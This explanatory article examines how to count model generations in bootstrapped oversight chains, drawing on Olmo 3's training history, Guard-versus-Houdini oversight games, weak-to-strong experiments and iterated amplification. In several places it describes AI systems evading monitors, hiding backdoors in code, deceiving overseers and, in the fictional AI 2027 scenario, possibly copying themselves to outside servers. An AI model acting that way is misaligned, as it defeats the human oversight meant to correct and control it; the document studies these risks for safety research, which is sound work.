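# What counts as a model generation when training checkpoints improve continuously

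## Checkpoints, releases and models that supervise their successors

People usually call an AI model a new generation when its maker gives it a new name or number, as when GPT-4 came after GPT-3. The term matters more in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. Several alignment proposals rely on a chain in which each generation of models helps to train, supervise and audit the next, until the chain reaches systems too capable for people to check unaided. The safety of such a chain depends partly on how many generations it has and how large the gaps between them are. Developers change their models far more often than they rename them, so the names are a poor guide to the generations in the chain.

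### From pre-training to release

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to predict text. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time. Strictly speaking, every adjustment produces a new model, but developers discard nearly all of them. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. A training run is one continuous stretch of training and may produce many checkpoints.

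Few developers publish what happens between a model's first weight update and the finished product. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, does so for its Olmo 3 family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of the larger version, which has 32 billion weights, almost day by day. In pre-training, the model practised predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) over 5.5 trillion tokens of text. This took about 45 days on 512 and later 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs). At 8 million tokens per update, that comes to roughly 690,000 updates, each producing a new set of weights.

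The team then midtrained the model on 100 billion tokens of higher-quality material with extra mathematics and code. They did this twice in parallel and merged the results by combining the checkpoints' weights into one set. They trained the merged model for about another day to handle longer documents, which produced the base model. Merging complicates a model's lineage because a merged model has more than one parent.

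Post-training turns a base model into one that answers questions and follows instructions. For Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons step by step before answering, it had three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked examples, some of them synthetic (written by a model). Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The team tried four settings in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming a checkpoint. The second stage was direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The third was about five days of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The whole sequence took about 56 days. Other developers use a different order. The developers of Apertus 1.5 8B, a Swiss open model that appears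 in *Represented but misread* (2026), put reinforcement learning before preference optimization and added a final alignment stage.

A release occurs when a developer makes a version available outside the company. Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025. In a 12 December update to its *Olmo 3* announcement, Ai2 said it had since resumed the reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and was publishing the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. The smaller base model, with 7 billion weights, had three separate lines of descent: one for reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applied reinforcement learning directly to the base. Counting intermediate stages and later refreshes, this model has at least thirteen published descendants.

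Companies that sell access to their models often add a stage that Ai2's account lacks, internal deployment, in which the company that built a model uses it for real work. This frequently starts before any release. A developer may also set a gate, a check that a checkpoint must pass before the developer allows a stated use, such as internal deployment or release. Ai2 used its evaluations between stages only to choose which checkpoint to carry forward.

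After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed until the next update. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing makes the evaluation useful because testers and users then deal with the same weights. Under continual learning, the weights keep changing in response to use, so test results start to go out of date immediately. The post gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that updates whenever a programmer accepts or rejects its suggestions. There is no natural point, whether after a million interactions or ten million, at which it becomes a new version. The post describes continual learning at scale as some way off for the most advanced models, but short update cycles already exist. Cursor, a maker of coding software,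 has updated its Composer model on a five-hour cycle.

### Overseeing a stronger model in steps

An overseer is the model, person or combination that trains, grades or audits another model. People can fill this role as long as they can tell good work from bad. Bootstrapped oversight is a proposal for what to do when they no longer can. A model that people already trust oversees a somewhat stronger one and, if that goes well, the stronger model oversees one stronger still. A handoff is the moment the newer model takes over as overseer, and the step size is the capability gap between an overseer and the model it oversees. The working definition of a generation is the stretch of development between two consecutive handoffs. People also use "generation" for a release, a base model or a checkpoint, so it is clearer to call those by their own names.

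If the capability steps between models are small, each overseer is nearly as capable as the model it supervises and should miss less. But smaller steps also mean more of them, and oversight has to succeed at every step, so the chances of success multiply. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this trade-off by treating each step as a game between a "Guard" and a "Houdini" that tries to get past it. Dividing a wide gap into more steps helped in games where the Guard has the advantage, while a single step looked best in games that favour the Houdini. The calculation treats the steps as independent, though the paper acknowledges that in practice errors might compound or shrink from one step to the next.

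Engels and colleagues could compare two steps with five because they had defined a step beforehand. The history of a real model doesn't come with such a definition, and until someone supplies one, there is no answer to whether a change was one large step or many small ones. For example, the change from Olmo 3 Think 32B to Olmo 3.1 Think 32B is one step if we count releases, but zero if we count base models, because both grew from the same base. It is also zero if we count training runs, provided that a resumed run is still the same run. If we count checkpoints, the number of steps is however many checkpoints the team saved in 21 days.

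### What could count as a step

Model generations are usually counted by release, because a release has a date and a name, and outsiders can see it. But this counts decisions to publish, which need not match changes in training. Ai2 gave the number 3.1 to a model made by continuing an old run for three more weeks. On the same day, it gave that number to Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, which it made by applying the recipe of a 7-billion-weight model to a larger base for the first time. Outsiders can also extend the numbering. AIML-TUDA took Ai2's 7-billion-weight reasoning model, ran about 1,850 more steps of reinforcement learning with the same recipe, and published the result as *Olmo 3.1 7B Think*. Counting releases also leaves out models that a company uses internally and never releases.

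Counting base models tracks a developer's big investments, its new pre-training runs. By this measure, Olmo 3 and 3.1 Think 32B belong to the same generation, as does the 3.1 chat model, whose base is listed as Olmo-3-32B in Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT*. Some regulation takes a similar approach. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a working draft from January of that year, argued that such thresholds assume that capability comes mainly from scaling up pre-training, and that they would be poorly targeted if it came from elsewhere. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article about the international scientific report of that name, attributes a growing share of the improvement to post-training.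 A count of base models leaves out the 21 extra days of Olmo training, which used about 12 per cent as much GPU time as pre-training had.

A training run does not always correspond to one release, although it looks like a firmer unit because engineers start and stop runs on purpose. The resumed Olmo run produced two released models. It is just as common for one model to take several runs. The first Olmo 3 Think 32B took a pre-training run, two midtraining runs, a long-context run and several rounds of post-training, in which the team repeated some stages to find good settings and did not carry every result forward. It is also not obvious when a run ends. Pre-training crashed and resumed, and nobody would call each restart a generation, but a pause of days or weeks with a public launch in the middle is harder to classify.

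Checkpoints are at least discrete objects that a tester can load and examine. Their number, though, is a setting. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that retraced the later training of a small Olmo 2 model, the researchers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates during midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, every 500 during preference optimization and every 200 during reinforcement learning. Halving those intervals would have doubled the number of "generations" and left the final model exactly as it was. Neighbouring checkpoints can also be nearly identical or far apart. The researchers behind *How2Everything* (2026) tested the 1-billion-weight Olmo 2 model at many points on how well it writes practical instructions:

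| Point in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Update 20,000 | 0.06 |
| Update 1,140,000 | 1.51 |
| Update 1,530,000 | 1.49 |
| Update 1,907,359 (end of pre-training) | 1.59 |
| After midtraining | 6.39 |
| After post-training | 5.96 |

The last 767,000 or so updates of pre-training changed the score by 0.08. Midtraining then quadrupled it, and post-training lowered it slightly. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from one benchmark and a very small model, with scores near the floor (a post-trained Olmo 3 32B gets 43.16), but they show that equal numbers of updates need not bring equal progress.

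Defining a step as a fixed gain in capability avoids that difficulty by measuring progress directly. Engels and colleagues do this with Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. They divide the gap between the first overseer and the final target into equal steps, so covering a 400-point gap in four steps puts each model 100 points above its overseer. But the size of a gain depends on the test. Ai2 reported that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B improved on its predecessor by more than 4 points on IFEval and more than 20 on IFBench, though both measure how well a model follows instructions. (The new model scored 93.8 on IFEval, which left little room for a larger gain.) A single general rating does not solve the problem either, because the same 100 points can make an overseer's job harder in one setting and easier in another. In the game where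 one model hides a flaw in code and another looks for it, the hider's results rose faster with general ability than the finder's did. In debate, the judge improved with general ability while the debaters stayed about level.

Finally, another way is to count each time a newer model takes over as overseer. These handoffs don't appear in version numbers or training logs, so counting them requires finding out which model graded the training answers, which one watched for misbehaviour, and when a newer model took over either job. A year of training under the same grader counts as one generation, so this method doesn't capture how far the student pulls ahead of the grader during that year.

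### Agent-2, which never finishes training

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) clearly illustrates the problem through a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds a series of models to speed up its own research. The scenario describes one future that its authors thought plausible and is not evidence of what any company has done.

In the January 2027 entry of *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain trains its model Agent-2 almost continuously by reinforcement learning. Agent-2 is "built to never really finish training", and OpenBrain updates its weights every day using data that the previous day's version generated. *AI 2027* had already called "finishes training" a bit of a misnomer for the previous model, Agent-1, because OpenBrain kept retraining parts of it to patch weaknesses. A footnote gives examples, such as extra practice in obscure programming languages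 or a course in using Slack. According to another footnote, a real company would release models more often than the story shows, but the smaller releases were left out for brevity, so the neat numbering is partly a simplification for the story.

In this scenario, counting releases, training runs, sets of weights or handoffs gives different numbers of generations. OpenBrain decides against releasing Agent-2 for the time being, so the number of releases stays the same while the model improves. The single training run has no end and produces a new set of weights each day, or about ninety between January and April. How often one model takes over from another depends on the job. Yesterday's Agent-2 produces training data for today's, so the model in that role changes daily. The model used for monitoring changes less often. In February an Agent-1 system is still watching the company's network traffic,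 and by April the staff are using Agent-2 to help supervise a new model, Agent-3. This keeps the human workload manageable, though the supervisor is now plainly weaker than the model it supervises. Since OpenBrain was still updating Agent-2 daily in March, an overseer can also change a good deal without anyone replacing it.

The scenario involves three separate rates: how often a model's weights change, how often somebody examines the current weights and could stop their use, and how often a newer model replaces the overseer. Agent-2's weights change daily, and the reader can infer that its overseer, at least for monitoring, is replaced roughly once every few months. The scenario is vague about how often the weights are checked. The safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself to outside servers and survive there, but the story does not mention whether anyone repeats the test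 on the next day's weights. OpenBrain could run that test every evening and still keep Agent-1 as the examiner for a year.

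## How the number of handoffs changes the odds of success

The first months of 2027 in the *AI 2027* story contain about ninety steps if each day's new weights count as a step, but only one if a step requires a change of monitoring model. This choice matters in a formula like the one Engels and colleagues use to calculate the chance that bootstrapped oversight succeeds. In one of their examples, the chance of success falls from about 18 per cent to one in two million when the number of steps rises from two to fifty. Whether that fall reflects anything in a model's training depends on what happens at each step.

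### The oversight games

Engels and colleagues had up to fourteen language models play each other in both roles and gave each model two ratings per game, one as Guard (G) and one as Houdini (H). The standard Elo formula turns the ratings into a chance of winning:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

With equal ratings the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in eleven.

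The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assume that general ability makes no difference below some minimum level, then raises the game rating in a straight line, and stops helping once a player has mastered the game. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. The slope of the line is the number of game points gained for each general point. Oversight gets easier as models improve if the Guard's slope is steeper than the Houdini's, and harder if it is shallower.

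| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of more general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must work out which player is secretly eliminating them | Helps both sides, the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side after three rounds of argument | Helps the judge, hardly changes the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a hidden fault in a program | Helps both sides, the saboteur more | 10.0% |
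| Wargames | A monitor must stop a fictional company's AI from escaping over five simulated months | Helps the monitor, hardly changes the AI | 9.4% |

The last column assumes that the overseers use the best number of steps for each game. Debate looks far safer than the other three games partly because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the others. Backdoor Code perhaps looks worse than it should. More capable models were better at writing backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no better at fooling the Guard. The Houdini's steep slope therefore reflects skill at programming more than skill at deception.

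These percentages also rely on a good deal of extrapolation. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap the researchers could observe was 274 points. They reached 400 by extending the fitted lines and assuming that neither side's ability levels off. They acknowledge that Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of general ability, and that training models to behave adversarially would have been more realistic than prompting them to deceive, as they did. Many of the models were proprietary, so nobody outside the companies could retrain them.

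Winning a game also doesn't complete a handoff, which requires the stronger model to be fit to serve as the next Guard. In Mafia, for example, villagers can identify the Mafia player without making that player honest. Engels and colleagues simulated single games, and their protocols involve no training. The chain appears only in the calculation, which assumes that a Guard's win turns the model it oversaw into a trusted Guard.

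### Multiplying the steps

For a chain of n equal steps between the first Guard and the final Houdini, the overall chance of success is the product of the n Guards' separate chances. Engels and colleagues try every whole number n from 1 to 20 to find the one that gives the largest product.

When both slopes equal 1, every game in the chain has the same odds and the product simplifies to:

P(n) = [1 + 10^((d − g + g/n) / 400)]^(−n)

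Here g is the general gap, and d is the domain gap, which is how far the final Houdini's rating in this game exceeds the first Guard's. In one of the paper's examples, g is 500 and d is 300. The percentages below come from putting these values into the formula, not from an experiment.

| Steps (n) | General gap at each step | Guard's chance at each step | Chance that every Guard wins |
|---|---|---|---|
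| 1 | 500 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 250 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 167 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 100 | 64.0% | 10.7% |
| 10 | 50 | 70.3% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 10 | 74.9% | about 1 in 2 million |

Going from one step to two helps because the Guard's chance in each game nearly triples, which more than makes up for having to win twice. After that the gains shrink. Against a Houdini with the same general ability, the Guard would lead by 200 points in this game (500 minus 300) and win 76 per cent of the time. No step can do better than that, however finely we divide the gap. With more and more steps, the product of these chances approaches zero, so a chain that counts every checkpoint as a step is almost certain to fail.

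If the Guard has a larger advantage at equal ability, splitting the gap can help a great deal. With a general gap of 1,000 and the domain gap still at 300, a single step still succeeds 15 per cent of the time, but six steps succeed 76 per cent of the time. When the domain gap is fixed, a wider general gap makes oversight easier because Houdinis near the first Guard's level are weaker players, which makes the start of the chain easier.

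Without any such advantage, one step is best. If both gaps are 500, one step succeeds 5.3 per cent of the time and two steps succeed 3.7 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best in that balanced case and when the game becomes extremely hard for the Guard. Their numerical search suggests that one step is also best wherever the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability. In Backdoor Code, where the Guards start with an advantage but lose it as the models improve, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps.

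The formula also implies a smallest worthwhile step. As the game becomes very easy for the Guard, the best n approaches g × ln(10)/400, or about one step for every 174 rating points. With slopes of 1, the best n never exceeds this limit except through rounding. A 174-point step is more than half the distance between the weakest and strongest models in the study, so the best n is never close to one step per checkpoint. Problems arise when someone chooses the number of steps another way, such as by counting saved files, and puts that number into the formula.

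### Neighbouring checkpoints as separate trials

Saving more checkpoints doesn't change the final model, so it can't change a sound estimate of the danger. But if every checkpoint counts as a step, the product falls with each one saved. For checkpoints, the drop to one in two million is an artefact of treating each small change in the weights as a new and independent trial that the Guard has a one-in-four chance of losing.

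The odds for the same fifty steps, each with a success rate of 74.9 per cent, depend heavily on whether the steps are independent. If they are, the chain succeeds about once in two million attempts. If the same strengths and weaknesses in the overseer decide every game, the overseer wins all fifty or loses all fifty, and the chain succeeds 74.9 per cent of the time. If the steps fall into five groups of ten, with shared outcomes inside each group and independence between groups, the chain succeeds about 24 per cent of the time. Nobody has measured which of these cases is closest for real checkpoints, but full independence seems the least plausible, because neighbours in a training run share most of their weights and presumably most of their faults.

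Shared faults also make repeated checks less useful than they look. Suppose an overseer has a 76 per cent chance of catching a particular flaw and examines five successive checkpoints that all contain it. If the five examinations were independent, the chance of catching it at least once would be 99.9 per cent. But if the overseer misses the flaw only when it doesn't understand that type of flaw, it will repeat any miss at all five checkpoints, and the chance stays at 76 per cent. So a developer can't count a hundred checkpoints as a hundred independent dangers or a hundred independent inspections.

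Some evidence suggests that similar models share mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) fine-tuned larger "student" models on answers from smaller "supervisor" models. The students agreed with their supervisors more often than they would have if they had learned only the correct answers, and agreement was often higher than the supervisor's own accuracy. Students close to their supervisor in size repeated more of its errors than much larger students did. The paper compared models of different sizes, not checkpoints from one training run, which have far more in common.

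Human overseers don't automatically provide independent checks either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers written by GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. Participants became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong. The team also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered factual questions with a model's help. Those who went beyond a single turn with the model were less likely to answer correctly, but people may have talked longer about the questions they found hardest, so this doesn't show that the longer conversations caused the errors. In another of the team's experiments, reading arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but brought no overall advantage. A second check seems to help more when it adds something the first one lacked.

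It is possible to control risk over a sequence without assuming independent trials. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several weak overseers score each action that a stronger agent proposes, and penalise actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default, such as doing nothing. After each action the system adjusts the weight of the penalty:

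new weight = old weight + step × (observed harm − permitted rate)

The system becomes more cautious when harm occurs and less cautious when it doesn't. This keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below the permitted rate, even if an adversary chooses the situations, as long as enough caution eliminates the harm and the system can observe harm once it occurs. In tests on software tasks and text-based games, the measured rates closely matched the targets. A chain of overseers would be a harder case because the method only limits the rate of harm across successive actions by one agent. A permitted rate of 1 per cent would allow one failure in a hundred handoffs, and a single deceptive overseer could compromise every overseer after it. The harm might also stay hidden, in which case the system couldn't adjust to it.

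Dependence between steps can also make the odds of success lower than the product suggests. The formula counts each step as either a success or a failure, but a model might pass with a minor flaw, become the next overseer, and miss the same flaw in its successor along with a few others. Each step would then look like a success even though the standard was falling.

### A fixed risk and a risk that grows with distance

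A simple illustration separates the risk that comes from making a handoff from the risk that comes from the distance between overseer and model. It isn't a model of any real system, and its numbers are invented. Let D be the total distance that a chain has to cover and n the number of equal steps, each ending in a handoff. Each handoff carries a fixed hazard c, however small the step. Each step also carries a hazard that grows with the square of its length, a(D/n)². Over n steps this gives:

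total hazard = nc + aD²/n

The chance that nothing goes wrong is e raised to minus the total hazard. If D = 10 and a = c = 0.01, a single step has a total hazard of 1.01, so the chain succeeds 36 per cent of the time. With ten steps the hazard falls to 0.2 and the chain succeeds 82 per cent of the time. With a hundred steps the hazard is 1.01 again, and the success rate is back to 36 per cent. The best number of steps is D√(a/c), which here is 10, but the exact count isn't critical, since five steps or twenty still give 78 per cent.

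The table shows what happens under other assumptions. The linear case uses a hazard of 0.01 per unit of distance.

| Steps | Squared distance, fixed risk | Linear distance, fixed risk | Squared distance, no fixed risk | Linear distance, no fixed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 90% | 37% | 90% |
| 10 | 82% | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 36% | 33% | 99% | 90% |

When hazard is linear in step size, ten short steps carry the same distance risk as one long step over the same distance. Splitting the long step therefore gains nothing, and it does harm only if each handoff adds a fixed risk. When hazard grows faster than step size and handoffs add no fixed risk, more steps are always better, although the benefit of each extra step eventually becomes tiny.

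The formula from Engels and colleagues includes a fixed risk at each step. In the worked example, a Guard facing a Houdini of equal ability still loses 24 per cent of the time, equivalent to a fixed hazard of about 0.27. This may be reasonable if each step puts a new model in charge of oversight, because the new overseer may have a hidden fault that its predecessor missed, but it makes no sense for a checkpoint that is never given that role.

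The benefit of shorter steps also depends on a newer overseer taking over after each one, which is why the distance at each step in the illustration shrinks to D/n. If the original overseer examines all hundred checkpoints itself, it avoids the fixed risk of replacement, but by the end it is the full distance D behind the model. Frequent checks require some extra testing and can find a problem sooner, but they don't bring the overseer closer to the model.

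The same confusion can arise with time. Engels and colleagues suggest a "control half-life" for a world that goes through such chains at regular intervals, with a fixed probability each time of permanently losing control. At 1 per cent per occasion, it takes 69 occasions for the chance of remaining in control to fall to half, which is 69 years if the occasions are annual and 69 days if they are daily. But if risk follows the amount of change, each daily update carries only a small fraction of the 1 per cent risk from a year's worth of change, and the half-life is still about 69 years. The shorter half-life would be right only if every day brought a separate decision that could go wrong by itself.

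### What the distance might be

Elo points measure ability, but an overseer also needs to know whether a model's aims and habits have changed. *SAHOO* (2026), which proposes safeguards for AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, measures drift between versions by changes in the meaning, vocabulary and structure of a model's outputs, and in their overall statistics across runs. A version can change a lot on one measure and hardly at all on another. These measures could be used in D, though a model could become less trustworthy while keeping the same vocabulary and formatting.

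Drift, like gains in ability, is not proportional to the number of updates. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tracked 15 aspects of alignment while researchers adapted models to new tasks. Supervised fine-tuning produced the largest and fastest changes. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards improved task performance while changing alignment much less, though still somewhat. An overseer who reviews a model after every fixed number of checkpoints would therefore examine it too little during supervised fine-tuning or too much during reinforcement learning.

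The direction of change can also vary. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared how often harmful requests succeeded against earlier and later releases from four model families. The overall attack success rate rose by 8 per cent for GPT models and 10 per cent for Claude models, and fell by 7 per cent for Pixtral and 5 per cent for Qwen. Claude remained the safest family and Pixtral the riskiest. Within the GPT family, attacks that included images became more successful, while text-only attacks became less so. These results don't fit the assumption that every step loses the same small amount of alignment.

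Research on a related problem, gradual domain adaptation, has worked out the trade-off between distance and steps more rigorously. A classifier starts with labelled examples and must adapt to very different, unlabelled data. It moves through intermediate batches, using its current version to label each one and training the next version on those labels. A classic exercise is to recognise handwritten digits rotated by steadily larger angles. As in bootstrapped oversight, each version helps train its successor, but here the data change and the learner doesn't get larger.

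*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that the error after T steps is at most the starting error multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with T. It also constructs a case in which the error does grow exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Jumping straight to the final data can be worse in the same setting, leaving the classifier with an accuracy of zero.

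He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, derived a ceiling in which the per-step errors add instead of multiplying. Leaving out constants and minor terms, it is:

final error ≤ starting error + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

In this formula, n is the number of unlabelled examples at each step, not the number of steps, and Δ is the average distance between successive batches. TΔ is the total length of the route. Dividing a direct route into more steps leaves that length unchanged, which matches the linear case in the illustration. The T/√n term adds a fixed error at each step, because the classifier learns from a limited number of its own uncertain labels. The last term shrinks as more steps bring in more data. Together, these terms explain why a moderate number of steps often works best in experiments. More data per step can reduce the fixed error, but it might not help a chain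 of AI overseers, since extra data doesn't remove a blind spot that the overseer applies to every example.

### Experiments with repeated training

Machine-learning researchers have tested short chains in which each model trains the next. These tests resemble bootstrapped oversight more closely than a game of Mafia does, but most measure whether a skill improves, not whether the final model is safe.

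*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compared one large step with three smaller ones, in which two models of intermediate size passed labels up to the largest. The smaller steps improved results on chess puzzles, especially for the larger students. The gains were small on standard language tasks, and there were none on reward modelling, in which a model learns to predict which answers people prefer. The last result is discouraging because reward modelling is the closest of the three to aligning a model, though the tests of smaller steps outside chess were preliminary. This pattern is consistent with how the gap between supervisor and student affected each task. On chess, students recovered much less of their potential when the supervisor was far weaker, so shorter steps could help. A wider gap didn't reduce the share recovered on the other tasks, so dividing it made little difference.

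Some evidence suggests that shorter steps between models reduce deception. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) placed an intermediate model between a weak supervisor and a strong student, Mistral-7B. The extra step improved performance and consistently lowered measured deception. The paper suggests this is because the intermediate model knows some things the weak one doesn't, which gives the strong model fewer chances to deceive. The experiment used only one intermediate model, so it can't show where additional steps would stop helping.

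In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) ran a longer chain through the Qwen3 family, from a model with 0.6 billion weights to one with 14 billion. They also added a filter, a small neural network that uses the teacher's internal activity during each answer to estimate whether the answer is correct. The student trains only on the answers with the highest estimates. The table gives the 14-billion-weight model's scores on chess puzzles.

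| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| One step from the 0.6B model, no filter | 38.1 |
| Chain, no filter | 39.1 |
| One step from the 0.6B model, filtered | 44.1 |
| One step from the 8B model, filtered | 46.1 |
| Chain, filtered | 48.2 |
| Trained on the dataset's correct answers | 40.0 |

Without the filter, the chain gained one point over a single step. With it, the gain was 4.1 points, up from 1.5 at the 4-billion-weight model and 2.1 at the 8-billion one. So repeated handoffs don't have to reduce quality. The filtered chain even beat training on the official answers. In tests of a single filtered step, most of the benefit came from which puzzles the filter selected, and a little came from puzzles where the teacher's move was stronger than the dataset's recommended one. The filter also favoured easier puzzles, which explained part of the gain for the smaller students but not for the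 14-billion-weight model.

However, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the filter on puzzles with known solutions, which gave the chain an external source of truth that a chain of overseers might lack. The filter worked less well when they moved it to a different kind of task. No comparable answer key exists for questions such as whether a model is hiding its intentions. Some mistakes are also acceptable in an average puzzle score but might not be in a safety chain, because a student can do better than its teacher overall and still have a fault that makes it unfit to oversee its successor.

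Even a single step can fail under some conditions. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the data changed, a strong model trained on weak labels often performed worse than its supervisors. They combined several weak supervisors and learned how much weight to give each, which beat the alternatives by over 30 per cent on unfamiliar data. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, within its theoretical framework, training on a weak model's labels doesn't converge on the right answer, because the weak model's bias persists. If the same holds for overseers, part of the fixed risk at each handoff will remain however much data the developer collects.

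None of these experiments provides a value for c that a developer could use. They involve small models or narrow tasks, and few have more than three or four handoffs. There is no record from practice to use instead. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress on scalable oversight in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

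## When the teaching model is replaced: iterated amplification, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In the experiments with chains of models, each model finished training before it taught the next one, so the generations are easy to tell apart. In some other training designs, a model learns from answers or games that a copy of itself helped produce, and the copy improves while training continues. Such a run might contain one generation, hundreds, or no countable generations, depending on how the copy changes.

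### Learning from a team of copies

Iterated amplification is a method for training a model on questions that are too hard for a person to answer or grade. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed that the person get help from the model being trained. They call the person H, the model X, and the team of H and several copies of X Amplify(X). To answer a question, H breaks it into smaller ones, copies of X answer those, and H combines the results. X is then trained to give the team's answer by itself.

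One of their examples compares two designs for a city's public transport. H might ask how useful each design is, what it would cost and what could go wrong, and each of those questions splits into further ones. H also decides how to weigh cost against usefulness. This is how the person's values enter the training, since nobody writes them down as a score.

It would take a person far too long to do this for every training question, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate the person's part. Four processes then run in parallel:

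1. H answers some questions with help from X, and the system records each subquestion and answer.
2. H′ trains on these records to predict what H would do.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with copies of X.
4. X trains on the questions and answers from the third process.

At first X answers at random, so the team is only as good as H alone. X learns to answer the questions that H can answer unaided. H can then leave those to X and answer slightly harder ones, which X learns next. The team stays a little ahead of X and improves whenever X does, so nobody has to stop training to appoint a new teacher.

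This depends on a team of copies doing better than a single copy, but the teamwork can be very inefficient. According to Christiano and colleagues, X could still learn from ten copies that together did only 10 per cent better than one.

They tested the method on five small problems with known answers, and a hand-written algorithm played the part of H.

| Task | Question for the model | Times H was consulted |
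|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after many rounds of the same shuffle? | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables? | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of all the values that match a pattern? | 10,000 |

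In the shuffling task, for example, H can find an item's position after 20 rounds by asking where it is after 10, then where an item starting from there would be after 10 more. X learned all five tasks. It needed somewhat more training steps than a model trained on the correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question. But that model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only thousands of examples of how to split a question up.

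The experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems in this way. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, said that using an actual person would introduce complications and left that for later.

X was always less accurate than the team it imitated. On questions that needed one more level of splitting, the team was slightly less accurate than X was on questions one level below, because several of X's answers had to be right at once. Errors therefore multiply, as they do in a chain of separate overseers. But X keeps practising the easier questions while it learns the harder ones, so it can still correct early mistakes.

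The training did include one threshold. The problems started small and grew whenever X matched at least 85 per cent of the answers in its training data. This resembles a gate, but the answers came from the team, so X could pass by matching wrong answers. Passing also made the questions harder without changing X's role.

### A teacher that changes a little with every batch

The copies of X in the team were not quite the current X. An appendix to the paper explains that Christiano and colleagues used Polyak averaging, which blends a model's recent weights, over a horizon of 1,000 batches of training data. In its usual form, the calculation after each batch is:

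teacher's new weights = 0.999 × teacher's old weights + 0.001 × learner's current weights

The teacher therefore lags behind the learner. Early experiments suggested that this lag made training more stable, and it didn't slow learning much. Christiano and colleagues compare the teacher to the target network in Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. The target network is a delayed copy of the model that supplies the values the model trains towards.

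With this kind of averaging, the teacher changes with every batch but is never replaced all at once. After about 693 batches, half of the teacher's weights come from learners produced during those batches, and we could call that a generation. If we required 90 per cent instead of half, a generation would last about 2,300 batches. Neither number corresponds to an event in training, so for a teacher like this the length of the delay is more informative than a count of generations.

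### Intermittent oversight

When the teacher keeps changing, it is also unclear when to inspect the learner. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes inspecting it whenever the target model changes. Hubinger worried that a model trained to imitate a trustworthy team might end up with different aims from the team's and might deceive its overseers about them. In his version of amplification, the team of person and model therefore inspects the learner for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, as well as providing the answers that the learner imitates. The team can use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour.

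Suppose a person and version 5 of a model answer questions together, and the learner becomes version 6 by imitating them. Before version 6 replaces version 5 in the team, the person inspects it with version 5's help. Hubinger argues that this guarantees an overseer at least as strong as any team the learner has imitated. The guarantee holds because inspections and replacements happen together.

Hubinger points out two gaps in the guarantee. First, a learner can become stronger than its targets, for instance by finding a more compact way to do what the team does. He thinks the method needs this kind of compression to be practical, so the gap would exist whenever the method worked well. Second, a stronger overseer can still lose if hiding deception is easier than finding it. The balance between the two sides varied a lot across the games that Engels and colleagues studied. Hubinger expects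 the balance to depend mainly on the transparency tools.

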